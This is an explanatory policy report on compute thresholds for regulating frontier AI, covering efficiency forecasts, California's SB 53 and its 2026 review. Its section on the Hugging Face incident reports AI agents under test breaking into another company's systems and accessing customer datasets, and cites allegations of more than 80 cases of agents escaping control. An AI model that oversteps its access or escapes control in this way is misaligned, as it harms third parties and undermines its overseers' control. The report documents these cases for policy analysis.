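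Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40% of all AI computing would go to training released models was probably too high, at least for OpenAI. Media reports analysed by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. Even if training GPT-4.5 cost $500 million, that was only a tenth of the estimated $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

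An older forecast predicted the timing more accurately. When the largest runs were just above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok 3's training almost certainly passed 10^26 FLOP in 2024, though xAI released the model in 2025.

### How secrecy affects the count

Published estimates have become a poor basis for counting models above the threshold. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that half of the notable models tracked by Our World in Data have no compute estimate. That half includes almost all the leading models of the previous year, and no developer had directly reported the compute of any model on her timeline of leading models.

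The estimates that exist can be off by a factor of 30 or more, as Bachler (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, but the evidence for Grok 3 and Grok 4 is much better.

Missing estimates make the count too low, because most of the models without estimates are the ones most likely to be above the threshold. Errors in the remaining estimates can make it too high, as Nesov's earlier guess for Claude Opus 4 probably did. These errors may not cancel out, so a count of two models is best treated as a minimum.

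Secrecy also makes the forecasts hard to judge. Epoch AI fitted its projection to models with known compute, and even in 2023 compute was known for only 44 of the 70 notable base models. If developers disclose less, the published count can fall behind the forecast even when the number of large training runs grows as expected.

### Better algorithms lower the compute needed

Larger training runs bring more models above a fixed threshold, but better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

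They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Then they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods and data, such as Llama 2. Within a family, differences in score come mainly from differences in compute, and the score rises by about 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. After allowing for this effect, they found that better methods still raised the scores of leading models by 0.297 a year. The equivalent saving in compute is:

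e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

With the required compute falling sixfold each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train V3. At the same rate, a result that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would have needed about 1.1 × 10^25 when Trump revoked it almost 15 months later.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold, depending on which Llama family they used to measure the effect of compute, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. Earlier studies cited by Epoch AI found improvements of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which would put the compute needed after one year between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The rate may also differ between small and large training runs, but Ho and colleagues did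 not have enough data to test this.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its capability score was higher, at 2.65 compared with 2.09. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that scores rise by about 0.3 points a year at a fixed amount of compute, which is roughly half the difference between those two models.

In a November 2026 post quoted by Mowshowitz, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that more efficient use of compute seemed to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, models just below a fixed threshold could improve faster than the historical rate implies.

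### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy for companies to understand and plan around. The usual objection is that it eventually covers too many models. Epoch AI argued that a regulator would have to expand its staff or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning suggested another option, lighter duties for less risky models.

This problem would have been smaller under the order than the forecasts imply, because the order put the reporting duty on companies, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule would have had each company file quarterly. If xAI trained five models above the threshold, the government would have had more to read but would still have dealt with only one company.

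Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that move with the largest training run. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The 90% intervals for individual years had lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds of 25 to 35.

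A threshold tied to the largest released model would have kept the number of covered models stable, but one company's very large training run could have exempted most of its competitors. At the start of 2025, the largest released model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been a tenth of that, 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. After Grok 3's release, it would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the next update. A new model with the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have been exempt, although such a model would have been no safer than before the update.

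A moving threshold also depends on knowing the size of the largest training run. A regulator that relied on public estimates in 2026 would still have been using Grok 4 as the largest run. It would need confidential reports from developers to set the threshold properly.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on the source of the danger. If a model is risky because of what it can do, the size of other companies' models is irrelevant, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the main concern is new and untested abilities, it makes sense to concentrate on the models whose training compute is closest to that of the largest run. Even then, selecting models by compute can pick the wrong ones, since GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less compute.

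Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many more models overall. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the level some proposals now favour, by the end of 2026, and 165 by the end of 2028. Keeping pace with a sixfold yearly improvement would be harder still, because the threshold would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP within two years and would then cover developers with far smaller budgets.

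What happened in 2025 and 2026 gives little support for raising the threshold automatically, since few models are known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP and many leading ones stayed below it. A fixed threshold that officials review regularly looks more sensible, and the order allowed for this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

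Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would reflect better algorithms and data. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would not capture the training that made o1 and DeepSeek-R1 so much better at mathematics than the models they were built on.

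## California's use of the same threshold in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the revoked federal order. The law is the closest available test of how the federal threshold might have worked had it lasted. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this because the law's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to include it. The compute threshold was probably not the reason.

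### What the law counts

The California Department of Technology publishes the law's definitions and must review them every year. A model's total compute includes the original training run and all the developer's later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The federal order left open whether later training counts, which could decide a borderline case such as OpenAI's o3. A new version's total also includes the compute of the version it was built on, so every later version of a model above the threshold is above it too. The definition does not mention synthetic data or the training of a larger "teacher" model.

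California's law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. Because intended operations count, a developer can qualify before finishing a run, but only once training has begun. xAI would have qualified when it started training Grok 3 in the autumn of 2024, whereas the federal order probably applied while the run was still being planned. A start-up does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's very large model.

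The law's heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a yearly safety framework, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, as Morrison Foerster explains. Smaller frontier developers must still report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days.

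| | Federal order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training after the original run | Not specified | Counted |
| Planned runs | Covered | Covered only once training starts |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Publish safety information, report serious incidents and summarise internal risks |
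| Who can change the threshold | Secretary of Commerce | State legislature |

Because of these differences, SB 53 provides only limited evidence about the federal order. California does not collect training plans, so its law cannot show whether early notice of large runs would have been useful. A 10^26 FLOP threshold also covers different models in 2026 than it did in 2023. At the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a result that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have needed only about 2 × 10^24 by January 2026. The federal threshold might not have stayed at 10^26 until then, since the Secretary of Commerce could have changed it without new legislation.

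### Which developers are covered

California does not publish a list of frontier developers. Grok 3 alone qualifies xAI, since the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That request makes most sense if OpenAI expected the law to apply to it.

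The state seems to take the same view. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, refers to "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents that summer. Taken literally, the phrase implies that each had trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. But the order is not a finding about any developer's training compute, and it may use "large frontier developers" loosely.

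SB 53 can cover a company without covering most of its models. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so those models are not "frontier models" under the law. Anthropic must still have a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it only has to report incidents that involve frontier models. The federal order would have had a similar gap, because it also required reports on particular models.

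### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself announced the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase seems to refer to how serious an incident must be to require reporting, rather than to the compute threshold.

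The law's list of critical safety incidents, as summarised in the National Law Review, includes loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury. It also includes deceptive behaviour by a model that subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The first category does not fit, because the reported harm was to computer systems and data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The second is more debatable, because it requires judging whether the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

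Newsom's order asked for advice on updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones. This is the best official evidence that the gap was in the definition. If the compute threshold had been the obstacle, changing the definition would not have been enough.

The compute threshold could also have kept the incident from being reportable. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its 2026 models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models involved legally counted as frontier models. But a lower threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable as a loss of control, because the law would still have required a death or injury.

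OpenAI's proposal would also leave the compute threshold unchanged. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. That bill also used 10^26 operations, so the two bills differed much more in the duties they imposed than in their compute threshold.

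The narrow incident definition may have kept many other cases from being reported to the state. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests but made only 27 public. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

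Bonta sued under California's public nuisance rules and its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The state is also seeking court orders against OpenAI and the surrender of profits.

The federal order would not have required a report of the incident either, because it imposed no general duty to report incidents. But it might have given the government an earlier warning if the models involved were above 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI had tested their hacking abilities, because companies had to share the results of such tests. The order would have required nothing if the models were below the threshold.

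### The autumn 2026 review

Newsom's order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The order listed four subjects: independent auditors inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and the definition of a critical safety incident. The compute threshold was not on the list, though the agency was free to consider other changes.

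The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised the agency's recommendations on 18 November. The agency recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also recommended giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

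None of these recommendations replaces 10^26 with another number. The most relevant one is that the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, those standards would apply to a company regardless of how much compute it used. Such a law would need another way to separate AI companies from the many businesses that only use or adapt a model. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work with the legislature from January 2027 to implement the recommendations.

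SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to review the compute threshold and advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. The department collected public comments until June 2026.

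The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can usually predict whether they will cross a compute threshold, because they plan the size of a large run before it starts. California makes this a little harder by counting later training, since a developer may not know at the outset how much reinforcement learning a model will need. Outsiders have difficulty verifying compute, as the uncertainty over GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows.

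The law also requires the department to consider thresholds used elsewhere, so it has reason to look at the European Union's 10^25. If Congress adopted a federal definition, the department would have to align its recommendation with it as far as the law's purposes allowed.

California's legislators expected the threshold to need revision, mostly because they thought it might eventually cover too much. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, links the annual review to the prospect that more developers would cross 10^26 as computing improved. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also mention the opposite problem, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Anthropic's compute disclosure of December 2026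 shows that some models at the frontier are also below the threshold, a problem those findings do not describe.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer through rulemaking, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Legislators had removed that power by September. The department can now only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to pass.

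### The case for 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering models from large developers starting at 10^25 FLOP. Efficiency improvements are a good argument for a reduction of about that size. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. A threshold of 10^25 in June 2026 would cover models roughly as capable as those that needed 10^26 in March 2025. By the same calculation, it would be as outdated by autumn 2027 as 10^26 was in June 2026.

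The change would bring in many more of Anthropic's own models. It would still miss very efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

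This concern is fair if we consider only the cost of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 30% a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its projections, the same run will cost less than $4 million in five years.

A revenue test can answer most of this objection. SB 53's test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis. Legislators later raised it from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's September analysis. Among developers with models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 FLOP, a $500 million test would presumably have exempted Inflection AI, the start-up behind Inflection-2, but would have kept Nvidia, which trained Nemotron-4 340B.

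SB 53's revenue test exempts small developers only from the heavier duties, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would require those above 10^25 to report incidents. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by applying the lower threshold only to large developers.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how powerful a company's models are. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells much. SB 53 partly deals with this by counting affiliates' revenue, but an independent laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties.

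A test based on spending would catch such a company. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold but covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation favours keeping such laws narrow and worries that states are choosing incompatible tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's choice of which companies to cover could therefore influence rules beyond the state.
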